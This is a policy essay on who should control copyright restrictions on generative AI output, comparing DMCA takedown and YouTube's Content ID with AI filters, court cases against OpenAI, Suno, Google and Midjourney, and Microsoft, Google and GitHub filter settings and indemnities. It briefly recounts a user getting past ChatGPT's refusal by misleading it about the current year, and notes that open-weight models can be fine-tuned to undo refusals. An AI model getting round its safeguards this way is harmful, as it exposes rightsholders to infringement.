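# Who should control restrictions on AI output: lessons from copyright filtering on online platforms

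## How copyright filters and AI output restrictions work, and who can set them

Copyright filtering automatically compares what people upload to an online service with a collection of known works. When an upload matches, the service can block it, or leave it up and pass advertising money to the copyright owner. Large platforms have worked this way since the 2000s. Companies that make generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code on request, similarly restrict what their systems will produce, partly to keep other people's works out of the results. An output restriction is any measure that stops or changes what a model (the trained program that generates the output) would otherwise produce. Some restrictions are fixed by the company that trained the model. Others come with a setting, and it is not obvious who should control the setting or who should be responsible for the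 results when somebody changes it.

Suppose a company sells an app for planning parties. The app runs on a language model trained by another firm, which also supplies a filter to stop the app printing long passages of song lyrics. The company finds that the filter also blocks old carols that anyone may copy, so it switches the filter off. A user then asks for the full lyrics of a recent hit and gets them, and the songwriter wants to know whom to sue.

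One candidate is the developer, which trains a model and decides what it can do before anyone else receives it. Another is the deployer, which builds a service on a model and offers it to others; here, that is the party-planning company. The third is the user, who prompts the service and receives the output. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In this case, the developer made the filter removable and trained the model on text that included the song, the deployer removed the filter, and the user asked for the output. A court would have to decide who is directly liable for their own infringement and who is secondarily liable for causing, encouraging or profiting from someone else's.

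### Notice and takedown

Congress dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 1998, when it decided what a website owed to the owners of works that its users had posted. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 512 to the Copyright Act. Section 512, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, creates four safe harbours, which are rules that shield a service from liability for its users' acts if it meets set conditions. They cover services that transmit material, keep temporary copies of it, host it for users or link to it.

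A hosting service keeps its protection if it acts quickly once it knows of particular infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate cases and name an agent to receive complaints. The protection covers only claims for money, so a court can still order the service to disable particular material or close an account.

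The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a page of guidance, breaks the complaint procedure into five steps:

1. The rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright, sends a notice. It identifies the work and the offending material, gives enough information to locate that material, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use.
2. The service promptly removes the material or disables access to it.
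3. The service tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury a belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The user must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The service restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the rightsholder reports that it has gone to court.

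No judge looks at the material before it comes down. A service may also ignore a notice, at the risk of losing its protection.

This scheme does not require a service to look for infringement. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for a billion dollars over 63,497 clips, arguing that YouTube knew infringement was widespread on its site. Sag (2017) recounts in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that the courts held YouTube would lose its safe harbour only if it knew of specific, identifiable infringements. Sag thinks the ruling fits the statute. A platform may know that Viacom owns a programme and still be unable to tell whether a given clip is authorised, because media companies often posted their own material through agents and fake accounts to generate publicity.

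The law thus left rightsholders to search for infringement, but several of the largest platforms took on the task themselves. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most of the 29 providers still received few enough notices for people to read them. Nine, including some of the dominant services in their fields, had automated the process or gone further than the statute requires, a practice the researchers call "DMCA Plus". They were responding to the volume of machine-generated notices and to threats of litigation. The researchers drew their samples from an archive of over 108 million removal requests from six months, most of them to Google's web search. One provider that filters uploads described the legal risk of hosting music or video without a filter as "potentially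 catastrophic", although it knew that the DMCA did not require one.

YouTube's own motives are less certain. Sag reads its filter as a response to the Viacom suit, and so a victory of sorts for a plaintiff whose legal theory failed. He also reports a rival explanation from the law professor Justin Hughes: Google wanted to sell targeted advertising on YouTube, and a company that tracks who watches what would find it hard to deny knowing what was on its site. The two accounts are compatible. Filtering gave platforms something to offer in licensing talks as well, since a rightsholder who earns money from a match has a reason to leave the video up. (In the EU, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive has since put legal pressure on platforms to keep protected works off their sites.)

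### Content ID step by step

YouTube grants access to its filter, Content ID, only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that users frequently upload, so a songwriter with a handful of songs may well not qualify alone. An accepted owner delivers a reference file, a copy of the recording or film, and lists the countries in which it holds the rights. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars reference files of public-domain recordings, works that the owner holds only under a non-exclusive licence, and karaoke versions and sound-alikes, which are too hard to tell apart from other recordings. It also makes the owner responsible for avoiding claims that interfere with authorised uses.

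The software then compares the file with known works. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Urban and colleagues explain that a hash catches only identical copies, because a different compression format, a slight change of pitch or an extra second of silence produces a different code. Fingerprint matching can recognise altered copies because it compares a compact digital signature of how a file looks or sounds with a database of signatures of known works. Content ID checks new uploads this way and also works back through older videos, starting with recent and popular ones. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video in the owner's name and applies the owner's standing instruction. For new uploads, it applies the instruction before the video goes public.

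YouTube's *What are policies?* calls that instruction a policy. A policy applies one of three actions to the video. "Block" keeps viewers from watching it. "Monetize" shows it with advertisements, and the uploader sometimes gets a share of the revenue. "Track" leaves it up without advertisements and collects viewing figures for the owner. Policies consist of if-then rules, usually about the viewer's location. An owner could, for example, monetise a video in the United States and Canada and block it everywhere else.

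Owners can also decide which matches are worth claiming. YouTube lets them specify whether the sound, the picture or both must match, and how much of the upload or the reference must match, by length or percentage. They can also have a person review matches before any claim takes effect. If an owner chooses no policy, YouTube applies its default, which is to monetise in all countries. If one company owns the pictures and another owns the soundtrack, and their instructions conflict, YouTube applies the more restrictive one, according to its *How policies are applied*.

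YouTube makes some decisions itself. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, it blocks any short vertical video of between one and three minutes that has an active claim, whatever policy the copyright owner chose. The uploader acts last, and can cut or mute the claimed part, replace the song, leave the claim alone or dispute it.

Other platforms have divided the work differently. Urban and colleagues report that in 2016 a commercial fingerprinting service supplied Vimeo's matching technology, and Vimeo decided whether to block the matches the service found. On YouTube, a private system called Content ID has almost replaced the statutory process. It handled 99.43% of copyright actions on the site in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, though that share doesn't measure how many of the claims were right.

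### Where AI output can be restricted

Restrictions can be applied at more points in an AI service than on an upload site, because more steps come before the user sees anything. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe these steps as a supply chain. Creative works become data, somebody compiles the data into a training set, and a developer trains a model on it. The developer or another firm may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. A deployer builds the model into a service, which produces an output when a user enters a prompt.

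Developers can first restrict a model's output during training. They can leave works out of the training data, or use people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust it until it tends to refuse certain requests. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, gives the example of the human moderators whose work taught ChatGPT not to generate hateful language. System instructions come later and cost far less. The deployer attaches this text to every conversation, for example to tell the model to summarise songs but never print their lyrics. The model usually follows these instructions, but it is not guaranteed to.

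Filters sit outside the model. An input filter examines the prompt and stops some requests before the model processes them. Gahntz reports that the image generator Midjourney used one to reject prompts containing certain anatomical terms, such as "cervix", whatever the purpose. An output filter examines what the model has produced. The programming assistant GitHub Copilot has offered an optional one that compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub, and proposes something else if they match.

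Contract terms influence people's behavior but don't directly block output. A developer can suspend the account of a user who breaks its usage policy, or offer an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages.

The table shows who can usually do what when a deployer reaches the model through the developer's service.

| Point of restriction | Developer | Deployer | User |
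|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses the data and trains the model to refuse | Can fine-tune if the developer offers that | None |
| System instructions | Can add its own | Writes those for its service | Usually cannot edit them |
| Input filter | Can run one on all requests | Can add one, or change the developer's if allowed | Sometimes has a setting |
| Output filter | Can run one on all outputs | Can add one, or change the developer's if allowed | Sometimes has a setting |
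| Contract terms | Binds deployers and its own customers | Binds its users | Accepts them or goes elsewhere |

When a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), anyone with the skill and hardware can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to undo some of its training. The remaining way to control its use is to limit access to the files. In 2022 Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan after concluding that no licence or access conditions would confine it to research.

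A restriction is fixed if deployers and users cannot change it, and configurable if one of them can loosen it, tighten it or switch it off. Copilot's filter is configurable. A refusal that the developer has trained into a model it keeps on its own servers is meant to be fixed, but users sometimes get round it. Lee and colleagues show ChatGPT generating the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes for a user who had misled it about the current year. A restriction can also be configurable for deployers and fixed for users. In the party app, the company could switch the lyrics filter on or off, but its customers could not.

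The songwriter couldn't change the settings either. On YouTube, the owner of a work normally decides what happens when Content ID finds a match. But the people who make, sell or use an AI service usually control its settings, so the owner of a work has to persuade one of them or sue.

### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

A platform's copyright filter compares a finished file with a list of works. Checking a model's output for verbatim lyrics is about the closest equivalent. Most cases are harder, because a model generates something new for each request and the result can resemble a protected work in countless ways, such as a translated verse, a familiar character in a new pose, or a melody with two bars altered. Even exact copying can get past a filter that has a threshold. Lee and colleagues point out that 149 matching characters of code would not have triggered Copilot's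 filter, although a passage of that length could raise a copyright question. They judged in 2024 that filtering a model's output is harder than filtering YouTube, and that it is an unsolved technical problem even for a company with a list of works to avoid.

Even a perfect match would not show whether the copying was lawful. US law permits fair use of protected works for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting, and courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Other countries have their own exceptions. Sag compares two YouTube videos that use the song "Endless Love". One sets the whole recording to photographs of peaceful scenery, which he considers plainly not fair use. The other plays about a minute of it over footage of George W. Bush and Tony Blair to comment on their alliance before the Iraq war, which he considers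 plainly fair. A fingerprint would find the same song in both. Sag thinks software could learn to flag likely fair uses, such as a video that rearranges clips from a film and intersperses them with other material, as a reviewer might. An AI service often has less information about the intended use, since a critic and the owner of a pirate lyrics site can type the same request.

Notice and takedown also assumes that there is a copy somebody can remove. A notice has to help the service locate the material, but the party app has no page containing the lyrics. It generated them for one user and may generate them again for the next. The model's parameters remain, and the model can reconstruct the words from them. Lee and colleagues describe the techniques for removing a single work from a trained model as new and poorly understood, so the practical response to a complaint is likely to be another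 filter. If a court decided that the parameters themselves amount to a copy of the song, a developer that had released them could be directly liable, whatever any deployer did later.

Rightsholders can search for infringing uploads, but much AI output is never made public, and they cannot search other people's conversations with a chatbot. The songwriter in the example depended on hearing about one. Mistaken blocking is also harder to see, because a user whose request fails has only the refusal to show others, whereas an uploader still has the removed video. Gahntz suggested that AI companies publish how often and why they reject prompts, much as social media companies report on their moderation.

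The safe harbours of section 512 probably do not cover generative AI. Lee and colleagues examine all four. The protections for transmitting material and for keeping temporary copies require the service to pass the material on unmodified, but a model is useful because it modifies and combines what it learned. The hosting protection comes closer to applying, but it covers material stored at the direction of a user, and developers choose their own training data. It could still cover files that users upload for fine-tuning. The protection for links fits only a service that sends people to other sites, as a chatbot with a web-search tool might.

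The songwriter would therefore have to rely on the ordinary rules of direct and secondary liability, without a takedown procedure. If the song's copyright was registered in time, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for the work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Lee and colleagues point out that this could seriously threaten an individual user but would matter little to OpenAI or Google. Legal costs are also a heavier burden for individuals, which they think helps explain why several AI companies have offered to indemnify their users.

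## The case for making developers responsible

Many rightsholders would want the songwriter to be able to sue the developer. The developer chose the training data, built a model that can reproduce the song, and earns money when people use that model. If a thousand companies build services on the model, the developer can also run one filter that covers them all, and the songwriter doesn't have to find out which companies switched theirs off.

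GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, has pressed this view in court, though it wants payment more than blocking. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* argues that AI providers need a licence to use the society's repertoire and must pay the songwriters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA seeks fees for training, for outputs, and for users' later use of the outputs, such as publishing them. Making developers responsible therefore need not mean that they block everything. A developer that bought such a licence could let the party app print lyrics, much as YouTube leaves a video up when the owner chooses to monetise it.

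### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA first tested ChatGPT with simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German hit by Kristina Bach. ChatGPT returned lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. GEMA sued over nine songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour.

The court first compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics. It could conclude this without seeing the training data, because a prompt that gives little more than a song's title cannot supply the words. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. But in the judges' view, the model contained the lyrics in a form that it could reproduce, which was already a copy under German law.

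EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court accepted that this exception covers the first stage, when a developer gathers text and makes it machine-readable, but did not think it covers training that leaves songs in the model. On this reasoning, OpenAI had infringed copyright before any user typed a prompt, so even a perfect output filter would not have prevented the infringement.

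Meese reports that the court also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, because OpenAI controlled the process that produced them. A user could take over that control by provoking an output, but a simple prompt was not enough. OpenAI remained liable even though some of GEMA's tests used agents that a user had configured on top of its GPT-4o model.

The person who asks the party app for the full lyrics of a hit would probably count as a simple prompter, but the user who misled ChatGPT about the year to get pictures of Calvin and Hobbes might not. The case over the nine songs did not test where provocation begins. This could matter a great deal, because a developer will naturally say that any determined user provoked the output.

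The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much it used the songs and what it earned from them. The order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The judges recognised that a developer cannot easily remove a work from a trained model, but they still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists ways to comply, including filters, internal rules on outputs, licences and retraining. A filter would deal only with outputs, so complying with the ban on reproducing the lyrics in the models seems to require a licence or a new model that has not memorised the songs.

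The judgment is not final. According to MME (2026), OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### GEMA v Suno

The same court ruled similarly on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service generates music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes a dispute over six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Suno did not deny training on them. Relatively simple prompts made the service reproduce them, and the judges again treated memorisation as copying that the text and data mining exception did not cover.

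The court went further on outputs, finding that Suno had infringed the right to make the songs available to the public by giving them to users, as the law firm CMS explains in a summary of the case. It also found that Suno had obtained works by stream-ripping, or saving music streams as files. Suno must stop using the songs without consent, provide information and pay damages. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reported on the day of the ruling that the court had not set the amount of damages and that Suno could appeal.

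The German judges also made findings against Suno under American copyright law, which Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* calls "fairly remarkable". GEMA interprets these findings to mean that Suno's training in the United States broke American law. American judges have so far been less sure that training infringes copyright, as the cases below show.

Outside copyright, a Munich court has also treated an AI company as the author of what its system generates. Techdirt reported in July 2026 on a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams. The court classed Google as a direct infringer because the summary was its own content rather than a list of other people's pages. Section 512 treats hosting services in almost the opposite way. YouTube can point to the user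 who uploaded a clip, whereas Google's own system generated the false claims about the publishers.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule on any of this. Its first generative AI case comes from Hungary, where Like Company runs news sites that depend on advertising. One of them reported that a singer called Kozsó hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the dolphins, details that were not in the article.

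Like Company bases its claim on a related right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. The technique also differs from the one in the Munich cases, because Gemini can retrieve web pages while it prepares an answer and so can repeat an article that its model never memorised.

An Advocate General advises the Court before its judges deliberate. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) gave this advice on 3 November 2026. He wants the Court to focus on Gemini's answers because there was no evidence that Google had trained the model on Like Company's articles.

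According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar thinks anyone may repeat the facts in a news story. But an answer can infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. Bypassing a paywall or another effective technical barrier can also make the copying unlawful. Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license any article they leave freely accessible. Szpunar also thought the dolphin summary probably did not meet the test for infringement.

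Szpunar's opinion separately considers whether the chatbot's provider is the one who carries out these uses. He would hold the provider responsible if the uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

The difference between these conditions matters for filters. Suppose a company sells a chatbot whose whole purpose is to rewrite newspaper articles so that customers can cancel their subscriptions. Szpunar would probably hold the company responsible even if the chatbot had some safeguards. The developer of a general assistant that occasionally repeats too much of an article would have a defence if its safeguards worked. A good filter could therefore protect a company under Szpunar's second condition, but the Munich court asked who controlled the process, and under that test the filter is, if anything, further evidence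 of control.

At the hearing, one judge asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might reproduce memorised text. According to Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced these articles. If "effective" meant perfect, no provider could meet the standard. A lower standard would require the Court, or the national judges who apply its ruling, to decide how many failures are acceptable.

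Szpunar also disagrees with the Munich court about training. He considers the training questions hypothetical and advises the Court not to answer them. If it does, he advises that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, though he warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional. If the Court followed him, GEMA could have trouble defending the finding that OpenAI infringed by training its model, while the finding on outputs would be less vulnerable. His opinion does not bind the Court, which will rule later.

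In these cases, OpenAI, Suno and Google had each trained a model and run the service that people used, so no judge had to choose between a developer and a deployer. Szpunar writes about the provider of an online chatbot. In the party example, that could well be the party-planning company, which would struggle to show credible safeguards after switching off its only one. The Munich finding about the model, by contrast, would cover the developer no matter who ran the service, at least if German law applied.

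### The studios and Midjourney

American rightsholders argue that developers could have blocked infringing output. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. In their complaint, they point out that the image generator already had technical measures against violence and nudity. They argue that Midjourney could have used similar measures to refuse prompts for their characters, or to check images before showing them to subscribers. Midjourney was able to reject the word "cervix", so it will not easily convince a court that it was unable to block "Darth Vader".

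Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September. It alleged that Midjourney had blocked subscribers from turning images of the studio's characters into videos, then lifted the restriction. If the studio can prove this, there is little doubt that a filter is feasible, and the argument shifts to why Midjourney removed it.

Midjourney replied to Disney and Universal that its terms forbid users to infringe, and that people have lawful reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including fan art, experimentation and social criticism. Some of those uses would probably be fair use, and a filter that looked for Darth Vader's helmet would block them too.

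The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement because its own system copies and displays the characters. They also argue that it is secondarily liable for what its subscribers create. The secondary claim is more vulnerable to Cox v Sony, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on an internet provider's responsibility for its customers' piracy. It also fits the facts less well, because Midjourney's model draws the pictures itself, while an internet provider carries files that other people made.

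### How filters help a developer defend its training

Two American rulings from June 2025 give developers another reason to filter outputs. In one, Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, although he did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated copies. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them, and that the plaintiffs did not allege that any had. Alsup wrote that the case would be different if users had seen infringing outputs.

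Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in Kadrey v Meta. Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat text from their training data. Even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any of them. This made it hard for the plaintiffs to argue that people would use Llama to read the books for free.

Chhabria was more worried about a harm that no output filter can prevent. AI could flood the market with competing books that copy nothing from the originals, and he thought this would often defeat fair use. The authors lost largely because they had not produced evidence of this harm. Alsup had rejected the same theory, so the two judges reached the same result but disagreed about what a developer owes to authors whose books it does not reproduce.

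Neither judge held that a developer must have a filter, but a developer that relies on fair use has a strong reason to keep one, and perhaps to prevent deployers from changing it. If a deployer can switch the filter off, somebody may obtain infringing outputs, and the absence of such outputs mattered in Bartz. The developer then risks losing its defence for the training of the whole model, which could be far more serious than a dispute over one song. In Munich, by contrast, a filter does not help the developer once a court finds that the model has memorised the work.

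A third American case is an example of a fixed restriction as a legal obligation. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement on part of the dispute, in which Anthropic promised to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply guardrails to its future models and products. Anthropic may redesign the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond.

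This agreement adapts the complaint procedure of section 512 to suit a model better. The publishers report a weakness in Anthropic's restrictions, rather than asking for the removal of a particular copy, and Anthropic looks into it. But they still have to find the weakness, which means paying people to question a chatbot about songs, and the procedure does nothing for songwriters outside the case. It also gives users no way to complain if the model refuses to print an old carol. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic had infringed copyright or whether it could lawfully train on the lyrics.

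### The EU code of practice

The European Commission included a similar duty in its industry-wide code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code's copyright chapter promise to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

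The output measure applies whether the developer runs its own service or supplies the model to another company. The party-planning company's supplier therefore could not defend itself by saying that somebody else had built the app. It might argue that it had supplied a filter, but the code does not specify whether a safeguard remains appropriate when a deployer can remove it with one setting.

For models under free and open-source licences, the code replaces the contractual ban with a warning in the documentation. This concession is sensible because the developer has no user accounts to suspend, but a warning will stop very few people. The technical duty still applies, and the developer has to meet it through training before releasing the model. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

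### Reasonable alternative designs

Even if a developer takes every sensible precaution, its model can still produce an infringing output. One way to deal with this is to borrow a test from American product liability law. A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. For example, someone injured by a saw without a blade guard can propose the guard as the alternative, and the court considers how much harm it would have prevented, what it would have cost and whether the saw would still cut.

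In the party app case, the test would let the songwriter point to a design that the developer could have used. The developer might have removed duplicate copies of songs from the training data, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly. It might have compared outputs with a list of lyrics. Or it might have let the party-planning company exempt carols from the filter without turning the whole filter off. A single on-off switch is hard to defend because this exemption would have given the company what it wanted and still protected the hit song. If no such design was available at a reasonable cost, the developer would not be liable for the occasional failure.

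The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a related rule for copyright in 2024. They would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to reduce infringement. If a company had done enough, its practices would count as fair use. Courts would then examine the company's precautions as a whole rather than each output. Szpunar's condition about credible and effective measures is similar, although he based it on EU law and it concerned a different right.

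The attraction of a design test is that it rewards a developer for improving its filter. Liability for every infringing output does too, but it also rewards crude filters, because the developer pays for the songs it lets through and not for the carols it wrongly blocks. A court applying a design test can count both mistakes, but only if someone tells it about the carols, and neither the songwriter who sues nor the developer has much reason to. The songwriter may also need the developer's internal records to show that a better design existed, and the developer knows more than any judge about what the alternatives would have cost.

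### What developers cannot see, and what small ones cannot afford

The hardest problem for this view is that a developer often lacks the information needed to tell whether an output is lawful. If the party-planning company had bought a licence to display lyrics, its app could lawfully show words that would infringe copyright in another app, even in answer to the same prompt. The developer could ask deployers for proof of their licences and adjust the filter for each one. That would work for a few large customers, but it would be slow and expensive for thousands of small ones, whose licences may cover only some countries or songs. Fair use is even harder to verify, because no document proves it in advance and the prompt rarely reveals what the output is for.

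Supporters of developer responsibility can reply that a licence covering the model and everything built on it, which is roughly what GEMA wants, would make these checks unnecessary. Such a licence works best where one society represents most of the relevant owners, as GEMA can claim to do for much of German music. No single organisation can license all the photographs or blog posts in a training set.

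Such licences also favour companies that can pay for them. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a submission by copyright scholars in the Like Company case, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. The society doubts that this would solve the problems of creators' consent or revenue sharing. Its worry is most convincing for developers that publish their models. A small laboratory that has released its model's parameters cannot run a filter on its own servers and improve it every week, as Google can. On the Munich court's reasoning, the laboratory would have to license the songs or keep them out of the training data.

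Moving the duty away from developers still burdens small firms. The party-planning company has no machine-learning staff and no list of protected lyrics, so it is less able to build a good filter than almost any laboratory that can train a model. If the developer does not supply one, the company will probably buy one from a specialist or go without.

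## The case for letting deployers set the restrictions and answer for their choices

The party-planning company may be bad at building filters, but unlike the developer, it knows which songs it has licensed, who its customers are and what they want the lyrics for. Cloud companies and many of their business customers therefore think the deployer should choose the setting. Under their approach, the developer supplies a filter that is on by default, and a deployer with a good reason can loosen it but then bears the risk.

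Legal economists defend rules like this by arguing that whoever could most easily have avoided a loss should bear it. Here that is the company, which can check its own licences in a few minutes. It can switch the filter off and get its carols back if it is sure of its licence, or leave the filter on if it is unsure.

Deployers also differ in how much filtering they want. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes EdChat, a chatbot that South Australia's education department tested with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers. The department's director of digital architecture, Simon Chapman, complained that public chatbots had "no guardrails around how students might interact with" them, and the department used Microsoft's filters instead. The example comes from a vendor describing a satisfied customer, and the department was more worried about harmful content than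 copyright. But a school and a publisher of crime novels need different settings, and a single setting fixed by the developer would not suit both.

### What deployers can change

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and supplies filters that a developer might otherwise provide. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four filters for harmful content, covering violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm. Each grades text by severity and by default blocks anything rated medium or higher. Any customer can change the threshold, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed" customers may apply, and Microsoft is not currently granting that status.

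Two filters check for copied material. One compares the model's output with known texts, such as song lyrics, recipes and selected web pages, and the other compares it with public code. Both are on by default. Any deployer can switch them off without permission, but needs permission to remove the filter on violent scenes.

Google does nearly the reverse of Microsoft. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google Cloud lets deployers set the harm filters for its Gemini models, and these have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deployers cannot change the filters for child sexual abuse material or the protection against "recitation", the repetition of copyrighted text. Neither company explains its choice. Microsoft may be willing to let customers control the copyright filter because those who switch it off lose the company's legal protection.

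Deployers can do more than turn a filter on or off. Microsoft lets them run a filter in "annotate" mode, which labels a match but lets it through, and choose a different configuration for each request. The party-planning company could use one configuration when a customer picks a carol from a menu and a stricter one for everything else. But Microsoft warns that a set of filters assigned to an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) completely replaces the set on the underlying model. A company could configure its model carefully and then accidentally undo that work by giving the agent a looser set.

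A deployer can also let its users make some of the choices. Microsoft lets people who use its Copilot Chat at work turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation, for example to summarise offensive material, but only if their administrator has enabled the option.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers Guardrails, a kit that deployers use to build their own filters, including banned topics and word lists. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on training when they sell access to their models directly, and deployers adjust the models' behaviour mostly through system instructions.

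### Blocking code that matches public code

GitHub Copilot's filter for public code has two settings, "Allow" and "Block". GitHub lets individual subscribers choose between them, but someone who gets Copilot through an employer must use the employer's setting.

With "Block" selected, most versions of Copilot hide suggestions that match or nearly match public code. With "Allow", they show where the matching code came from and which licence applies, if GitHub found one. When it introduced these references, GitHub (2023) argued that a programmer who sees the match can credit its author or use the original software library instead, options the programmer loses when matches are blocked.

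The feature affects few suggestions, since GitHub finds matches in less than one per cent of them. It can miss code published on other sites, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes the index every few months.

Copilot's coding agent, which works on programming tasks in the background, does not support the "Block" setting. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent still supplies the matching code and highlights it in the session log. A company that chose "Block" before adopting the agent could be receiving code it thought it had excluded, and would find out only if somebody read the logs.

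### How models rank instructions

Deployers' instructions can also conflict with what the developer has trained into the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the deployer (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those of the user, and finally defaults that a deployer or user can change. Deployers cannot override the rule that the model should respect creators' rights. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song and the model offers a summary instead.

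Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is looser. It tells the company's model, Claude, to treat a deployer, or "operator", much as an employee would a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Operators can restrict what users may change or give them more freedom, up to the level they have themselves. A short list of absolute prohibitions covers things like help with biological weapons but does not include copyright. Claude is supposed to care about creators' rights and weigh them against the value of legitimate uses such as quotation and parody.

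Suppose the party-planning company writes in its system instructions that it has licensed the hit song. Claude would probably give this claim some weight. A model that follows the Model Spec has less room to do so, although it could reason that printing licensed lyrics respects the songwriter's rights. Neither model can check the licence. In both cases, the developer decides how much control the deployer has and can change this by rewriting the document that guides the model.

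### What the indemnities require

Cloud companies discourage customers from loosening copyright filters mainly through their indemnities. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate. In its Product Terms, Microsoft makes this promise subject to five conditions:

- The customer did not disable, evade or interfere with the safety systems while producing the disputed output.
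- The customer did not use the output in a way that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe.
- The customer had sufficient rights to whatever it put into the product, including data for customising the model.
- The claim does not concern a trademark.
- If the product's safety systems are configurable, the customer had implemented every safeguard that Microsoft lists for it.

A customer that meets all five is also excused from its usual duty to defend Microsoft against such claims. If it fails any one of them, it loses this benefit too and may have to pay for Microsoft's defence as well as its own, depending on its licensing agreement.

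Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the safeguards. Google's conditions are more general. They exclude customers who disregard, disable or circumvent the citations, filters, instructions or other tools Google provides, according to an undated copy in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| Service | Condition on the matching filter | Other listed safeguards |
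|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, open text generation | On, and set to block | A filter against jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat the restrictions), a system instruction against infringement, tests and a report |
| Azure OpenAI, code generation | On, and set to block, or to label matches if the customer follows the cited licences | The same |
| Azure OpenAI, images | None listed | A system instruction against infringement, tests and a report |
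| GitHub Copilot | Set to "Block", or the customer follows the cited licences | None |
| Microsoft products with fixed safety systems | Not disabled or evaded | None |
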